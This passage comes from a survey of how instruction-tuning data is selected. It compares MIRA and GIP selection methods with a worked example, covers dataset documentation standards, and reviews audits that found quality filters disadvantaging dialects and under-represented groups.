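| MIRA, one cut-off for everything | 61.8 |
| MIRA, one cut-off per group | 64.2 |
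| MIRA, one cut-off per source | 62.9 |

The single cut-off did worse than random selection that preserved each source's share, even though it used the more careful ratings. The differences are small and may partly be noise. MIRA also applies to a stage before instruction tuning, and it groups data by kind, so a dialect could still disappear from every group.

*Aligning the Query Space* takes a different approach with GIP (Greedy Information Projection), which avoids redundancy. It starts with a score for each example, such as an AI model's quality rating, and selects the highest. It then adjusts the others:

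new score = old score − λ × (similarity to the chosen example) × (chosen example's score)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. Similarity is measured by meaning rather than gradients. In this invented example, λ is 1 and R is in a dialect.

| Candidate | First score | Similarity to P | Score after choosing P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | – | chosen |
| Q | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
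| R | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.23 |

GIP selects R next because Q adds little to P. But if the rating model undervalued the dialect and gave R a first score of 0.30, R's score would fall to 0.03 and GIP would select Q instead. The paper's limitations section describes this risk that undervalued examples will be neglected.

In the GSM8K test above, two versions of GIP scored 38.9 and 43.0 with 2.5% of the data, ahead of both LESS and random choice. The experiments use only English text and don't measure coverage of dialects or social groups, so a coverage audit is still necessary with either method.

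### What to document

The best-known documentation standard, *Datasheets for Datasets* by Gebru and colleagues (2021), lists questions for a dataset's creators. The questions cover which subpopulations the dataset identifies and how they are distributed. If the dataset is a sample from a larger one, they also cover how the creators chose the sample and whether it is representative. A selected subset is such a sample, so these questions apply even when the pool already has a datasheet. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) similarly calls for disclosing which groups and voices a training dataset represents and which may be missing.

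The *SoUnD Framework* (2023) turns this into specific tasks. For example, the developer calculates the share of text in each dialect the model should support, flags any shortage, and then rebalances the data or qualifies claims about what the model can do. The framework rates this task as high effort because it needs a dialect classifier.

None of these standards was written for influence-based selection. A useful record would add the target set and its origin, the warm-up data, the selection rule and budget, the coverage ratios, and every removal and replacement. The public version should leave out anything that could reveal a private target set.

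### Do developers run such audits?

Most published audits examine filters for pretraining data or image collections. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) ran articles from US school newspapers through a filter like the one used for GPT-3. The filter favoured writers from urban areas, larger schools, and places with more educated residents and more expensive homes. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that a common filter for captioned images removed data about under-represented groups at higher rates, which widened existing gaps.

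These filters don't use influence scores, but the text filter learned what to keep from examples of supposedly good writing, such as Wikipedia, books and news, which play much the same role as a target set. *AboutMe* also found that the choice of examples affects how filters treat websites by authors with different social roles and locations. This finding makes a similar effect in influence-based selection more plausible but doesn't show how large it would be.

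There is less evidence that audits change what developers do. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* describes a project to build a recruitment classifier, which its developers abandoned after they found bias in the training data and could not find better data. *Answering in the User's Variety* gives a smaller example, in which the researchers stopped using their software to pick dialect requests from WildChat once they saw how often it was wrong.

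None of the studies discussed here describes a developer who audited an influence-selected instruction subset for social groups, corrected it and then measured whether the model served those groups better. The closest result, the improvement from separate cut-offs in *MIRA*, concerns programming data.
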